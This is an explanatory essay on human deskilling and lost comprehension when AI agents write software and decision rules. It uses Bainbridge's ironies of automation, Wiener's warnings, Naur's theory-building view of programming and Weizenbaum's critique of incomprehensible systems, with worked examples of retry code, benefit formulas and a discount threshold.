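# Human Deskilling and Loss of Comprehension When Machines Write Code and Decision Rules

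## What could be lost when machines write code and rules

Deskilling is the loss of a skill through lack of use after a machine takes over the task. Researchers have studied it in pilots, doctors and drivers who follow satellite navigation. It is now also a concern in software, because AI systems write a large part of new code. The same concern applies to the rules that public offices and companies use to make decisions about people, such as who gets a benefit, who owes a debt and whose file an investigator opens first.

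Losing a skill isn't always harmful. Hardly any programmers today can write the numeric instructions that a processor executes, and few people mind, because compilers (the programs that translate code into those instructions) do it reliably. The broader worry about AI-written code and rules is that if no person has written or read a system, there may be nobody who can tell when it goes wrong, fix it, or explain it to someone it has harmed.

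### How a change to a program reaches its users

Source code is text in a programming language that gives a computer its instructions. Most software work is changing existing code. For example, a shop's website might send a message to the warehouse whenever a customer pays. Sometimes the warehouse computer is down and the message fails. The code then tries again every five seconds and gives up after three attempts, so the order is lost and a manager complains.

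A programmer reads the complaint, finds the responsible lines and looks up how others have dealt with the problem. The usual remedy is called exponential backoff with jitter, and *Agents That Teach* (Mehra, Suri and colleagues, 2026) uses a repair of this kind to payment messages as an example. The code doubles the wait after every failure and varies it randomly, so that hundreds of messages do not all reach the recovering computer in the same second. Before the nth retry it might wait 2ⁿ seconds, multiplied by a random number between 0.5 and 1.5. Eight retries are then spread over 2 + 4 + 8 + … + 256 = 510 seconds on average, so the shop can get through a breakdown of about eight minutes without losing orders, instead of losing them after fifteen seconds.

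The programmer also writes a test, a small second program that runs the first under known conditions and checks the result. This one simulates a warehouse that refuses three messages and checks that the fourth gets through. A test covers only the cases its author thought of. A specification is broader because it states, separately from the program, what the program is supposed to do. For the shop, it might read "every paid order reaches the warehouse exactly once".

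Next the programmer submits the change as a pull request, a proposal to merge it into the team's shared code that shows the old and new lines together. A colleague reads the change before it goes into use, a step called code review. The colleague happens to know that the warehouse sometimes receives a message but fails to confirm it. The shop's code would treat the missing confirmation as a failure and send the order again, and with eight retries a customer could receive nine toasters. The change therefore violates the specification even though it passes every test. The programmer gives each order a number so that the warehouse can recognise duplicates, and the colleague approves the change. When the new code goes live, two people know why the waits double and why the orders carry numbers.

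A coding agent is an AI system that edits files, runs programs and tests, and repeats until a task is done. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a team at OpenAI that built an internal product entirely with such agents. In five months, a group of three engineers, which later grew to seven, merged roughly 1,500 pull requests and about a million lines of code, none of it typed by a human. An engineer describes a task in a prompt. The agent reproduces the fault, records a video of it, writes a fix, runs the application to check the fix, records a second video, and opens a pull request. Other agents review the change, and the first agent answers their comments, fixes any build failures, and merges. It consults a person only when judgement is needed, and humans "may review pull requests, but aren't required to".

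Lopopolo warns that this way of working depends on tools the team built around its own code, and that nobody yet knows how well such a program stays coherent over the years. Agents need more steering elsewhere. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of how the company's researchers use agents, reports that people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours.

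Suppose the shop gives its complaint to an agent that works under the rules of Lopopolo's team. The agent may well get everything right, including the order numbers, because the fix is a textbook one and an AI reviewer could point out the missing confirmations. The manager sees that orders arrive, but no one at the shop has read the new lines. They are unreviewed code, meaning code in use that no person has read, whatever tests or AI checks it has passed. The reasons for the change may still be written down, because Lopopolo's team stores plans and design decisions beside the code for later agents to find. A person could read them too, but might not.

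Human reading never guaranteed the quality of code. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, an automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, when run over older code, this reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's chat site. Engineers had missed all of those bugs. Code can therefore be sound without a human reader, but people then lose one of the ordinary ways they come to understand it.

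### How much code AI writes

As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines merged into Anthropic's production code, up from the low single digits before February 2025. By the time the company filed to go public in October, the figure being cited was 90%, as LeMagIT reported in *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026). According to Google's *Cloud Next ‘26* (2026), AI generated 75% of the company's new code in April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn, and engineers approved it. Engineers can approve code without fully understanding it, so their approval is weak evidence of comprehension.

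These percentages depend heavily on what the company counts. Anthropic's 80% covers lines merged into production, while its leaders' public estimates of 90% or more also include scripts and experimental code. When the chief executive made an earlier claim of 90%, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated that the company-wide average was nearer to 50% of merged lines, with a minority of teams at 90%. A leading AI laboratory is also not a typical employer of programmers. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) notes that company figures and surveys track different work and that neither measures the share for the whole industry.

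The volume of code may matter more for comprehension than the percentage that machines write. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic cautions that this overstates the gain in real productivity, but an engineer who meant to read every line would still have eight times as many to read. The company reports that human review has become a bottleneck. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found the same thing across 718 firms, using the different dates at which the firms adopted AI tools to isolate the effect. After firms took up agents, programmers produced more code, but reviews took longer, drew more comments and more often sent the change back for revision, and part of the gain never turned into finished software.

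Teams can escape such a bottleneck by not reading the code, and some have even forbidden human review. It is hard to say how common unreviewed code has become. Amplifying (2026), a research site that tracks coding agents, looked at 268 merged pull requests by agents and found a human reviewer on 45.5% of them. The sample is small, and where no reviewer was recorded, the engineer who gave the agent its task may still have read the code.

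### Rules that decide about people

A decision rule is a formula, threshold, written rule or learned model that turns facts about a case into a decision or score. Many decision rules run as software, so everything above applies to them too. They also raise a separate difficulty, because most of the people who apply them are not programmers, and the people they are applied to have no say in them.

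The simplest kind is a formula that someone wrote by hand. For example, a housing benefit might pay 600 a month, less half of any income above 200. A claimant who earns 500 gets 600 − 0.5 × (500 − 200) = 450. The caseworker types in 500 and the screen shows 450. She can do this for years without knowing that there is a threshold or why it is 200.

Nobody writes the numbers in a learned model. Developers collect past cases, say 100,000 old claims, each marked with whether the office overpaid, and a program adjusts a set of numerical weights until the model's scores match those outcomes as closely as possible. A new claim might score 0.83, and the office investigates everything above 0.7. The developers can print out the weights, but a large model may have millions of them, and each records a pattern in old cases without the reason for it. If investigators used to check mainly one district,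 the overpayments they found will cluster there and the model will score that district's claims high, but the investigator working through the list will see only names and scores.

AI systems can also draft rules in ordinary language. An official might ask a chatbot for guidance on when two claimants count as a couple and get a sensible-looking page, including a clause that anyone who spends four nights a week at an address belongs to that household. The clause is easy to read, but no person chose the number four, and perhaps nobody has worked out how it affects a nurse on night shifts or separated parents who take turns living in the family home. Once the official has tidied and signed the page, it looks like any other rule. If a claimant later asks why the threshold is four nights and not five, the office may only be able to make up a reason.

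A clerk or a computer can apply each of these rules without understanding it, and clerks did so with paper rulebooks long before AI. But a person had normally thought about each rule in the rulebook while writing it, and a puzzled clerk could in principle ask the author. A learned model never had an author who thought through its rules. AI-drafted text may not have had one either, which is harder to notice because the text is readable.

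### Three losses, and how they come apart

Discussions of deskilling often conflate three things that can be lost separately. The first is a person's skill, such as the ability to write a program or calculate a benefit by hand. The second is a team's comprehension of a particular system, meaning its ability to explain what the system does and why, predict its behaviour and change it safely. The third is the power to govern the system, which means being able to detect when it is wrong, correct it, answer for it and stop it.

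Programmers can lose the ability to write code and still understand and control the software they are responsible for. Nolan (2026) reported in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* that Boris Cherny, who heads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, had written no code for more than two months by January 2026. Two months without practice is little evidence that he got worse at it. After five years, a programmer might no longer be able to write her company's retry code from scratch, yet still read every change the agents propose, know how the parts fit together, and be able to reverse any change. She would then have lost a skill but would still look after the software as well as before.

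Even highly skilled people can fail to understand the software they run. Suppose a group of veteran programmers takes over an online shop's software from a supplier that went bankrupt. They can write any code the shop needs, and they can switch the site off or restore last week's version. But they do not know why the orders carry numbers, and one of them may eventually delete the numbers as clutter. Software teams have always run this risk when staff left. When AI agents write the code, a team can lack this understanding even if nobody has left, a gap that programmers have started to call cognitive debt. One employee quoted by Anthropic described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

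People can lack the power to govern a system even when their skill and comprehension are intact. The caseworker, for example, might know the formula by heart, notice that the software treats a one-off repayment of wages as monthly income, and be able to calculate the right amount by hand. But if her screen has no field for a correction, the code belongs to a contractor, and her manager has no budget for a change, the claimant still gets too little. People can also keep the power to govern while handing over much of the work. By mid-August 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every workday of human labour, but according to the company, people still set the priorities and decided whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

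The three depend on one another over time. Someone who barely understands a system can stop it, but correcting it takes a good deal of understanding. Stopping it is a real option only if something can take its place. A benefits office that turns off its software on Monday still has to pay people on Friday. If its staff have all lost the skill of working out claims by hand, the office's formal power to turn off the software is of little use.

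Skill can be lost in two ways. Mehra and colleagues, who work at the consulting firm Accenture, describe how a programmer used to handle a fault by searching for answers, reading explanations, weighing alternatives, and writing a fix that he or she could justify. Programmers picked up much of their trade's knowledge as a by-product of that effort. Today the same programmer pastes the error into an agent and has a working fix in seconds. Someone with twenty years' experience no longer uses the old skill, which may decay, and that decay is called deskilling. Someone in a first job never develops the skill, which is called failure to acquire skill.

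Mehra and colleagues write mostly about "atrophy", although a good part of what they describe is learning that never took place. To show that people have lost a skill, researchers have to measure the same people before and after the machine arrives. They can show a failure to learn by comparing learners who had the machine with learners who did not. The remedies also differ, since a veteran may get an old skill back with some practice, while a beginner has to be taught it from the start. An employer may be slow to notice that beginners aren't learning, because a firm can run for years on what its older programmers remember and discover the problem only when they retire.

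## Why automation may weaken the people who supervise it

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, worried about a slow loss of this kind in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Computers were taking over the control of industrial plants, and many of the people who watched them had once run the process by hand. Bainbridge suspected that the plants depended on manual skills that later operators would not have. Her paper explains how automating most of a job can make the rest of it harder.

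### What the designer leaves to the operator

Designers who regard people as slow and unreliable automate as much of a plant as they can. The operator is left with whatever the designers could not work out how to automate, which Bainbridge calls "an arbitrary collection of tasks". These tasks include watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

Taking over from an automated system requires practice. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, with very few actions, while a novice overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. Physical skills decay without use, so after years of watching, a veteran may handle the plant like a novice. He may not be able to tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault in the plant or from his own clumsy adjustment. He also needs more skill than average when he takes over, because a plant that needs a person has usually gone wrong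 in some unusual way.

Taking over from an automated system also requires knowledge. People recall best what they use often, and operators learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, which classroom teaching can't replace. They also need to know what the plant is doing at that moment. Manual operators used to come in fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to find this out, but someone responding to an alarm has to act without that knowledge.

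The same steps apply to a programmer who supervises a coding agent. Suppose the online shop with the unreliable warehouse computer has left its code to an agent for two years. Customers start receiving double orders, and the agent's first three repairs make things worse. The programmer now has to trace an order through the code herself, which she hasn't done since the agent arrived. In The New Atlantis' *Stack Underflow*, a software engineer with more than ten years' experience describes taking a coding test, half for fun, and giving up. The engineer could have taught someone else the solution but could no longer write it. This is one person's account, with no earlier test for comparison, but it describes the kind of decay Bainbridge expected.

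The shop's programmer also needs to know why the code is built as it is, which the computer scientist Peter Naur called the theory of a program, and what changed this week. If she had written the changes, she would remember them. If she only approved them, she has a vaguer idea of them, and if she never read them, she has to learn about them from scratch.

The programmer is in some ways better off than a plant operator. Code doesn't change while someone reads it, and a team can often restore yesterday's version. Bainbridge recommends an automatic shutdown wherever that is simple and cheap, and she thinks people can be impressive problem solvers when they have time. But restoring the old code does not bring back parcels that have already shipped, and a programmer whose shop is losing money every minute is under much the same pressure as an operator.

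Bainbridge cites Norman Mackworth's vigilance experiments, which found that even highly motivated people cannot keep useful watch for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Designers therefore add alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm is broken. Some designers make the operator keep a log, but people can write down numbers without taking them in, just as a reviewer can click "approve" without taking in what they are approving.

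Even an alert operator may be unable to judge what the machine is doing. The owner installed the computer because it makes certain decisions faster and better than a person, but still wants a person to check them. The operator cannot follow the decisions in real time and can only check whether they look acceptable. A programmer is in a similar position when an agent proposes a cleverer fix than she could have written. She can study it for as long as she likes but may still lack the knowledge to find a flaw in it.

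Automatic control can also hide a failure by compensating for it, as the shop's retry code does. If the warehouse computer breaks down for one minute a day, then three, then seven, every order still gets through and nobody has a reason to look. The eight retries cover about 510 seconds, so the first breakdown longer than that will seem sudden even though the computer has been failing for months. Bainbridge recommends that automatic systems monitor for unusual movements and fail obviously. The shop could follow this advice by sending an alert whenever the number of retries climbs.

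Bainbridge also suggests letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or else having them practice on a simulator. Some operators seem to want manual control. At one automated plant she knew of, the operators took it back at night unless managers were there. A software team could likewise reserve some changes for people to write. But practice costs money, and Bainbridge points out that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training because their operators get the least practice. An employer will find that investment hard to justify when nothing has gone wrong for a year.

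Her paper is mostly reasoning, supported by small studies of process control and flying, so it does not show how fast a programmer's skills fade. But more and more programmers have the kind of job she describes. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, Vella and Blincoe (2026) surveyed professional engineers twice, six months apart, and proposed the name "supervisory engineering work" for directing, evaluating and correcting what an AI produces. In *The Ladder is Missing Rungs*, the technologist Alasdair Allan (2026) extends the worry to junior programmers. He describes a "supervision paradox" in which reliance on AI tools disrupts the learning of the people the industry will later need to oversee its autonomous systems.

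### Complacency and offloading

Automation complacency is psychologists' term for watching a machine less carefully because it has usually been right. Bainbridge expects it of any operator whose automatic system has run acceptably for a long time. Complacency can come from a sensible use of time as well as from a weakness of character. The mathematician Norbert Wiener pointed to the latter when, interviewed in U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, he called the danger of computers getting the upper hand "essentially intellectual laziness".

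Suppose one change in 200 contains a serious fault, and a careful half-hour reading always finds it. The reviewer then reads for 100 hours for each fault she catches. If a better agent makes such a fault once in 2,000 changes, she reads for 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work. Skimming is reasonable if the fault would take an afternoon to repair, but reckless if it would cut thousands of people's benefits. She won't learn the difference from experience, because 1,999 of every 2,000 changes she skims turn out fine.

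Cognitive offloading means handing mental work to an outside aid, such as a calendar, a map or an AI system. Unlike complacency, which affects how closely people watch, offloading affects what they learn and remember. Bainbridge draws on research by the psychologist Fergus Craik suggesting that people remember information better the more they have thought about its meaning. She wonders whether an operator would learn much about a plant from a display so clear that he never has to think. A programmer who relies on an agent's tidy summary of its changes could likewise learn little about the code.

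Most offloading does no harm. People who store telephone numbers on a phone lose very little, since the phone is nearly always there, a wrong number is obvious at once, and they don't need the digits for anything else. Offloading becomes risky when the aid may be missing in an emergency, when its errors are hard to see, or when people need the same knowledge for the work they still do. Code review is a clear example of the last case, because judging a change takes knowledge that reviewers would otherwise have gained by writing code.

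Handing work to a machine can even improve a person's thinking. In one study Bainbridge reviews, people controlled a single process better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. In another, pilots using an autopilot reported planning more deeply when the aircraft had an emergency, presumably because they were free to think about it. They reported planning less deeply in abnormal conditions outside the aircraft, which the autopilot was presumably handling. By analogy, a programmer gains if an agent writes the routine parts while she thinks about duplicate orders, but she gains less if the agent also decides what counts as a duplicate.

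Carefully checking a machine's output can also cancel the benefit of using it. Bainbridge describes an experiment in which a computer aid made performance worse, because the operators made the decisions anyway and then had to check the computer as well. This gives people a reason to stop either deciding or checking. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) uses the theory of technology dominance to describe how the loss of skill could reinforce itself. Firms adopt a tool because it is efficient, their workers lose skill, and the workers then rely on the tool more. Regular practice could break this loop.

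### Machines that outrun their supervisors

A skilled and attentive supervisor may still be too slow. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, allowed that people might in principle eventually understand every machine they build. But he worried that they might understand a machine only after it had finished its work, just as a car may hit a wall before its driver can react.

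Wiener's main example was a program that learned to play checkers. It reviewed past games and adjusted how much weight it gave to factors such as the number and mobility of the pieces, to match the games that ended in a win. After ten to twenty hours of this, it could beat its programmer, who had chosen the factors but could not foresee the weights. Wiener argued that such programming takes away people's "effective understanding" of many of the steps by which a machine reaches its conclusions, and that they need this understanding to know when to intervene.

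Wiener compared having an off switch without knowing when to press it to locomotor ataxia, a condition in which a patient's muscles work but he falls over because he cannot sense the position of his limbs. He imagined a factory owner who programs his bottle factory for maximum output. The owner can stop the machine at any time, but he goes bankrupt, surrounded by unsaleable bottles, before he learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier.

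To prevent harm, people must notice a problem, understand it and act before the harm occurs. Coding agents can make understanding the problem take longer. If agents make 50 changes a day and a team can read 20, 30 go unread each day, which adds up to 6,000 after 200 working days. When something breaks, the cause could be in any of those unread changes. Other agents can help search them, but the team then depends on an explanation it may not be able to check in time.

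Arthur Samuel, the IBM researcher who had written a well-known checkers program of this kind, replied to Wiener in the same journal four months later. In the passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he insists that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that, apart from occasional malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argues that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from rules the programmer set.

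*Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964) reports that Samuel expected machines to modify their own rules and program other machines, but only after people had shown them how. He thought this would require people to understand even more, so they would remain in control. He said his program beat him because its memory, accuracy and speed let it do in seconds an analysis that would take a person years, and that it used no technique people could not know.

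That explanation supports much of Wiener's argument. If an analysis takes a person years to repeat, nobody can check it during the game, however ordinary each step is. Wiener's point about time holds whether or not machines have a will. Samuel's claim that builders must understand more than their machines is less convincing today, because nobody writes the rules that a language model follows, and its developers may be unable to state them.

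Samuel did not change his mind. In comments on one of Wiener's earlier papers, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's later fears "largely unjustified" and regretted that Wiener had not lived to see how much good computers would do. Two decades of useful computers supported his view. But people wrote most of the software in those computers, so its good record is weak evidence about code that no person has written or read.

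### Why an employer might let skill go

Competition may not stop people from surrendering their judgement to computers. Burck was not very worried about this, arguing that a company that let it happen would make itself vulnerable to smarter competitors. That may be true where customers notice mistakes quickly, but a benefits office has no competitors, and programmers can stop understanding their company's code long before its customers see anything wrong. Competition also rewards firms for spending less on labour.

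Harry Braverman, a socialist and former coppersmith, argued in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) that employers have strong reasons to do away with skill. He reasoned that because workers sell their time rather than a fixed amount of work, employers have to control how they do the job to get the most from that time. Management therefore takes over the planning and leaves workers to carry out instructions.

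Dividing the work also makes it cheaper, as Charles Babbage pointed out in 1832. Suppose a ten-hour job includes two hours that need an expert, paid 60 an hour, and eight hours that anyone could do for 20 an hour. An expert who does the whole job costs 10 × 60 = 600. Splitting it costs 2 × 60 + 8 × 20 = 280. The employer saves more than half, but the person who does the simpler work never learns the expert's part. As *Labor, Capital, and Machine* (2026) summarises the theory, breaking up the work reduces training and cuts workers off from the process as a whole.

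Coding agents do not fit this pattern neatly. The agent writes the code, and the programmer still plans and checks it. Employers and clients may not pay more for this work, even though it sounds more senior. According to *From Producing to Validating* (2026), clients treat repairing AI-written code as easier work and pay less for it, but spotting a plausible-looking bug can take a more senior programmer than writing the function from scratch. Freelancers are the most exposed because they have less of the training and review culture that staff engineers rely on.

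Programmers may also have little say in how much they delegate. *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026) cites a study by Feng, Yun and Wang which found that company policy shaped junior developers' control over AI-assisted work more than personal preference did. A programmer who wants to write one change a week by hand, to stay in practice, may need her manager's permission.

Braverman's critics usually reply that automation creates skilled work as well as destroying it. Economists such as Clark Kerr and John Dunlop had already argued in 1960 that new technology demands more skill, and later critics accused Braverman of neglecting "reskilling". Attewell (1987), in *The Deskilling Controversy*, criticised the deskilling thesis on theoretical, empirical and methodological grounds. The broad statistics support the critics. American census data for the twentieth century show little overall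 change in the skill levels of major occupations, and studies that used official job classifications mostly found a modest rise. The effects of automation varied greatly between occupations.

Braverman's thesis therefore looks wrong as a claim about the whole economy, but average skill levels do not measure whether the people who supervise a machine can judge its work. If a factory replaces ten welders with one robot programmer, the average skill of its staff may rise while nobody left can recognise a bad weld. That loss matters only if the factory still needs a person to check the welds.

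### The compiler objection

The earliest programmers wrote the processor's instructions themselves or used assembly language, a notation close to those instructions. Once compilers took over the translation, most programmers stopped reading machine code, a skill that had been central to their trade. The engineer in The New Atlantis accepts that the lessons of assembly were "safely obsolete" by the time people worked in Python, a modern language that hides the processor almost completely. If AI agents are simply the next layer of translation, reading Python may soon be as unnecessary as reading machine code.

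This is the best reason to doubt that agents will cause a harmful loss of skill. The engineer rejects it, mainly by arguing that people who cannot read code are helpless when an agent gets stuck. Compilers rarely leave anyone stuck in that way.

Determinism is the difference between compilers and agents that people usually mention first, but it matters less than it seems. A compiler with the same settings normally turns the same source code into the same instructions, whereas an agent may write different programs in response to identical requests. Developers could make an agent much more repeatable, but it would then repeat its mistakes. New versions of a compiler often produce different instructions from old ones, and hardly anyone minds, because the program still does the same thing.

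A compiled program behaves as its source code specifies because source code has a defined meaning. The rules of a programming language determine that 600 − 0.5 × (500 − 200) equals 450 on any processor, so anyone can check whether the compiler got it right. These definitions do have gaps. C, for instance, leaves the behaviour of certain faulty programs open, and compilers have produced results that surprised programmers. But requests in English have far more gaps. "Try again when the warehouse doesn't answer" doesn't specify whether a customer may receive duplicate orders. The agent has to decide, and the person who made the request may never learn that there was a choice.

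Compiler faults and agents' mistakes also come to light differently. A popular compiler translates so many programs that a fault in it is likely to affect many users. One of them reports it, and everyone gets the fix. This is why a few specialists who still read machine code can protect millions of programmers who don't. When an agent misunderstands one shop's request, the mistake exists only in that shop's program. The agent's maker can train a better model, but the faulty code stays in place until someone at the shop or a customer runs into it.

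A programmer who uses a compiler keeps the source code, a complete description of the program that people can read, change and compile again. Someone who uses an agent may keep only a few sentences of instructions, which would produce a different program if given to another agent. The complete description is then the generated code, which perhaps nobody has read.

The analogy with compilers works well for skill but poorly for comprehension. Programmers who stopped reading machine code lost an ability, but they still wrote the source code and could explain, correct and stop their programs. A programmer who delegates only the typing, and reads and understands the result, is in nearly the same position. One who also delegates the design gives up understanding that programmers kept when they adopted compilers.

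More reliable agents would narrow the gap, though perhaps more slowly than their error rates fall. If an agent made a tenth as many faults per change but a team accepted eight times as many changes, total faults would fall by only a fifth. The remaining faults would also be rarer among the changes, so complacent reviewers would be less likely to catch them.

An agent that could reliably diagnose and repair its own failures would weaken the premise of Bainbridge's argument, because people would seldom have to take over. Agents can't yet do this on long tasks, where OpenAI's researchers still often had to step in. Better agents could also ask about the unconfirmed messages before writing any code. If teams kept precise specifications, and machines could check programs against them, specifications could take the place of source code. Most people could then stop reading code, as they stopped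 reading machine code, provided they understood the specification.

Even if a perfectly reliable agent wrote the software, somebody would still have to decide what it should do. A benefits office might ask for software that reduces overpayments, but a stricter rule will also stop some correct payments. The office would have to decide how many of those to accept, because skill at writing code doesn't settle that question.

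## What it means to understand a program

People who stop reading code still need to understand what their programs do and why. Being able to read every line is not enough for that. For example, an online shop might run this small Python function whenever a customer checks out:

```python
def discount(total):
    if total < 100:
        return 0
    if total <= 166:
        return 0.10 * total
    return 0.05 * total
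```

The function takes the price of the goods in an order and returns the amount to subtract. Orders below 100 get no discount, orders from 100 to 166 get 10% off, and larger orders get 5% off. All the shop's prices are whole numbers.

Anyone who knows a little Python can work out what a customer will pay. An order of 166 costs 166 − 16.60 = 149.40. An order of 167 costs 167 − 8.35 = 158.65, so adding an item worth 1 raises the bill by 9.25. A programmer can also calculate the effect of any change. Raising the threshold to 200, for example, would reduce the bill for an order of 180 from 171 to 162.

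But nobody can tell from these lines why the threshold is 166. The jump in price looks like a mistake and may be one. When a customer complains about the jump, the programmer can't tell whether the threshold still serves a purpose or is safe to remove.

Suppose the reason is that the shop at first sold only to customers in a neighboring country, where customs charged duty on parcels worth more than 150. An employee who has since left noticed that a 10% discount would bring orders of up to 166 under the limit (0.9 × 166 = 149.40, but 0.9 × 167 = 150.30). Larger orders would incur duty anyway, so the shop gave them a smaller discount.

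Years later, a colleague rounds the threshold down to 160 because it looks neater on the price list. The tests, which try orders of 50, 120 and 300, still pass. But customers abroad with orders between 161 and 166 now have to pay duty, and the shop may never find out why some of them stopped buying.

### Naur's theory of a program

The computer scientist Peter Naur argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that the main product of programming is knowledge like the employee's, and that documentation is secondary. He called this knowledge a theory, in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense of the word. Someone who has a theory can do a thing well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. To have Newton's theory of mechanics, for instance, a person must know that force equals mass times acceleration, but must also see how the law applies to pendulums and planets,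 and recognise other cases like them.

Naur argued that a programmer who has the theory of a program can do three things that go beyond the documentation. She can explain how each part of the program relates to the world, justify why each part is the way it is, and respond to a new demand with a change that suits the existing design. The employee who chose 166 could have explained that the total leaves out postage because customs ignored it, and she could have justified the threshold. If customs had raised the limit to 200, she could have moved the threshold to 222, the largest order that a 10% discount brings under 200.

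Naur's best-known evidence concerns two groups of programmers. Group A had written a compiler that worked very well. Group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger programming language on a different computer, and had the annotated program text, extensive written design discussion, and personal advice from group A. In several of the major extensions it sent to group A for review, group B had designed patches that would have destroyed the compiler's power and simplicity, instead of using facilities that the compiler already had and that the documentation discussed at length. Members of group A saw this instantly and proposed simple solutions within the existing structure.

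Other programmers in group B's organisation later took over the compiler without help from group A. After about ten years, a member of group A learned that the original structure was still visible, but that additions of many kinds had made it entirely ineffective.

Naur also describes a system of about 200,000 lines for monitoring industrial production. The producer's fault-finders had worked on it full time since its design. They relied almost entirely on what they already knew and the annotated program text, and couldn't think of any further documentation that would help them. Programmers at the customers' sites had the documentation and full guidance, yet they regularly ran into problems that the fault-finders easily solved.

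These cases led Naur to an explanation of why programs decay. Programmers can usually make a given change in many ways that all produce the requested behavior. Some of these ways extend the design naturally, while others are patches that make later changes harder. Only someone who has the theory can tell the difference, so a team without it can damage a program while meeting every request.

### Can a new team rebuild the theory from the text?

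Naur calls a program alive as long as a team that has its theory controls it. The program dies when that team breaks up, even if computers still run it and people still use its results. Its death becomes visible when someone asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. By this definition, a program that agents wrote and no person has understood was never alive.

A new team revives a program by rebuilding its theory. Naur called doing this from documentation alone "strictly impossible." He thought newcomers have to work closely with people who already have the theory, much as music students learn by playing under a teacher's guidance. If no such people are left, he preferred that the new team discard the program's old text and solve the problem afresh.

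His argument for impossibility starts from the claim that programmers must recognise similarities between a new demand and what the program already does. He held that nobody can reduce these similarities to rules, just as nobody can write down what makes two faces or two tunes alike. Even if that is true, readers can learn things from a text that its writer never stated as rules. Students learn much of mechanics from worked examples in textbooks. A new team can also run the program, change something, and see what breaks.

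Naur's cases support a more modest conclusion than that reviving a program's theory is strictly impossible. Group B produced a working compiler, and it overlooked ideas that were in the documentation, so its trouble was in absorbing them. Two cases from his own and his acquaintances' experience also can't show how often new teams fail. Naur himself goes on to make a claim that is much easier to believe, that revival is at best costly and may produce a theory that differs from the original and conflicts with parts of the program text.

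The shop has a more ordinary problem, which is that the employee never wrote down the reason for 166, though one sentence would have been enough. If she was the only one who knew it, no amount of skill at reading code will recover it with certainty.

### Programs that nobody can explain

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, worried about what happens when an organisation keeps acting on the output of a program that nobody understands. *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (Weizenbaum, 1972) contrasts programs based on an explicit theory, such as one that did applied mathematics, with the "enormous patchworks of programming techniques" that governments and armies relied on, including systems that selected targets in Vietnam.

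Teams of programmers often took many years to build such systems. By the time a system came into use, most of its programmers had left or moved on to other work, so nobody understood it just when people began to depend on it. As a result, Weizenbaum argued, organisations were making decisions by rules that "no one knows explicitly", and they could no longer change those rules, because any substantial change was likely to stop the whole system from working. He noted that nobody liked the operating systems of certain large computers, but they couldn't be abandoned because too many people depended on them.

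Weizenbaum also explained why such rules are hard to challenge. His father used to settle arguments by saying "it is written", but as a boy Weizenbaum could read the text, imagine the person who wrote it, and disagree. He thought that the Pentagon's systems had, in effect, no authors to disagree with. He added in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, in a passage that Edge reproduces, that a computer becomes indispensable once it is built so deeply into an organisation's structure that removing it would be fatal.

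Weizenbaum exaggerated when he called these systems immune to change, since organisations do replace old software, though often slowly and at great expense. He also gave readers few details with which to check his military examples. His point about authors may apply better to learned models than to the programs of his day, in which a person had at least written each patch. A University of St Andrews lecture slide, *What computers shouldn't do*, illustrates his worry with the chess computer Deep Blue, since a person may know how it works without knowing why it made a particular move against Garry Kasparov.

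Weizenbaum supervised a master's thesis on the subject, Ronni Rosenberg's *Incomprehensible Computer Systems* (1980). Rosenberg argued that whether a system is incomprehensible depends on who is using it and for what. An airline's reservation system might be clear to the clerks who use it every day but baffling to the analysts who have to modify it.

People can understand even a huge program if it follows a theory they know independently of it. Rosenberg's example was MACSYMA, a program for solving calculus problems. If MACSYMA gives sin(x²) as an integral of 2x cos(x²), a mathematician can confirm the answer by differentiating sin(x²) to get 2x cos(x²), without knowing anything about the code.

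Where people lack such a theory, they must either do the computer's work themselves or accept its output. Rosenberg quotes John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, as saying that a well-paid employee can't justify spending a week doing by hand what a computer does in five minutes. People who depend on a system they can't understand therefore have to trust it, and their belief that it is correct "reduces to faith".

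Faith may be too strong a word, because people can have good reason to trust something they don't understand, such as a compiler that millions of others use. A program that people can't understand is more likely to force them to trust it when nobody has checked its results. A caseworker who doubts a benefit payment can check it against the formula in the law, much as a MACSYMA user can check a result using calculus, but she has no comparable way to check a risk score of 0.83.

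Computerisation can also replace the knowledge that a program was supposed to capture. Rosenberg describes how Bank of America, while designing a computer system in the late 1960s, discovered that no set of rules completely governed its banking. Staff had handled many unusual transactions case by case. The bank had to establish rules for the computer, which discouraged those personal decisions. Someone who later studied the program could have understood its rules perfectly and still not known how staff used to handle unusual transactions, or why.

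### Cognitive debt

In 1992, the programmer Ward Cunningham introduced the metaphor of debt for the trade-off between releasing immature code early and having to do more work on it later. Margaret-Anne Storey, who studies software engineering at the University of Victoria in Canada, extends the metaphor to understanding in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026). She describes a team of students in her entrepreneurship course who were building a product quickly. By the eighth week, simple changes were breaking things in unexpected places. The students blamed messy code, but none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together.

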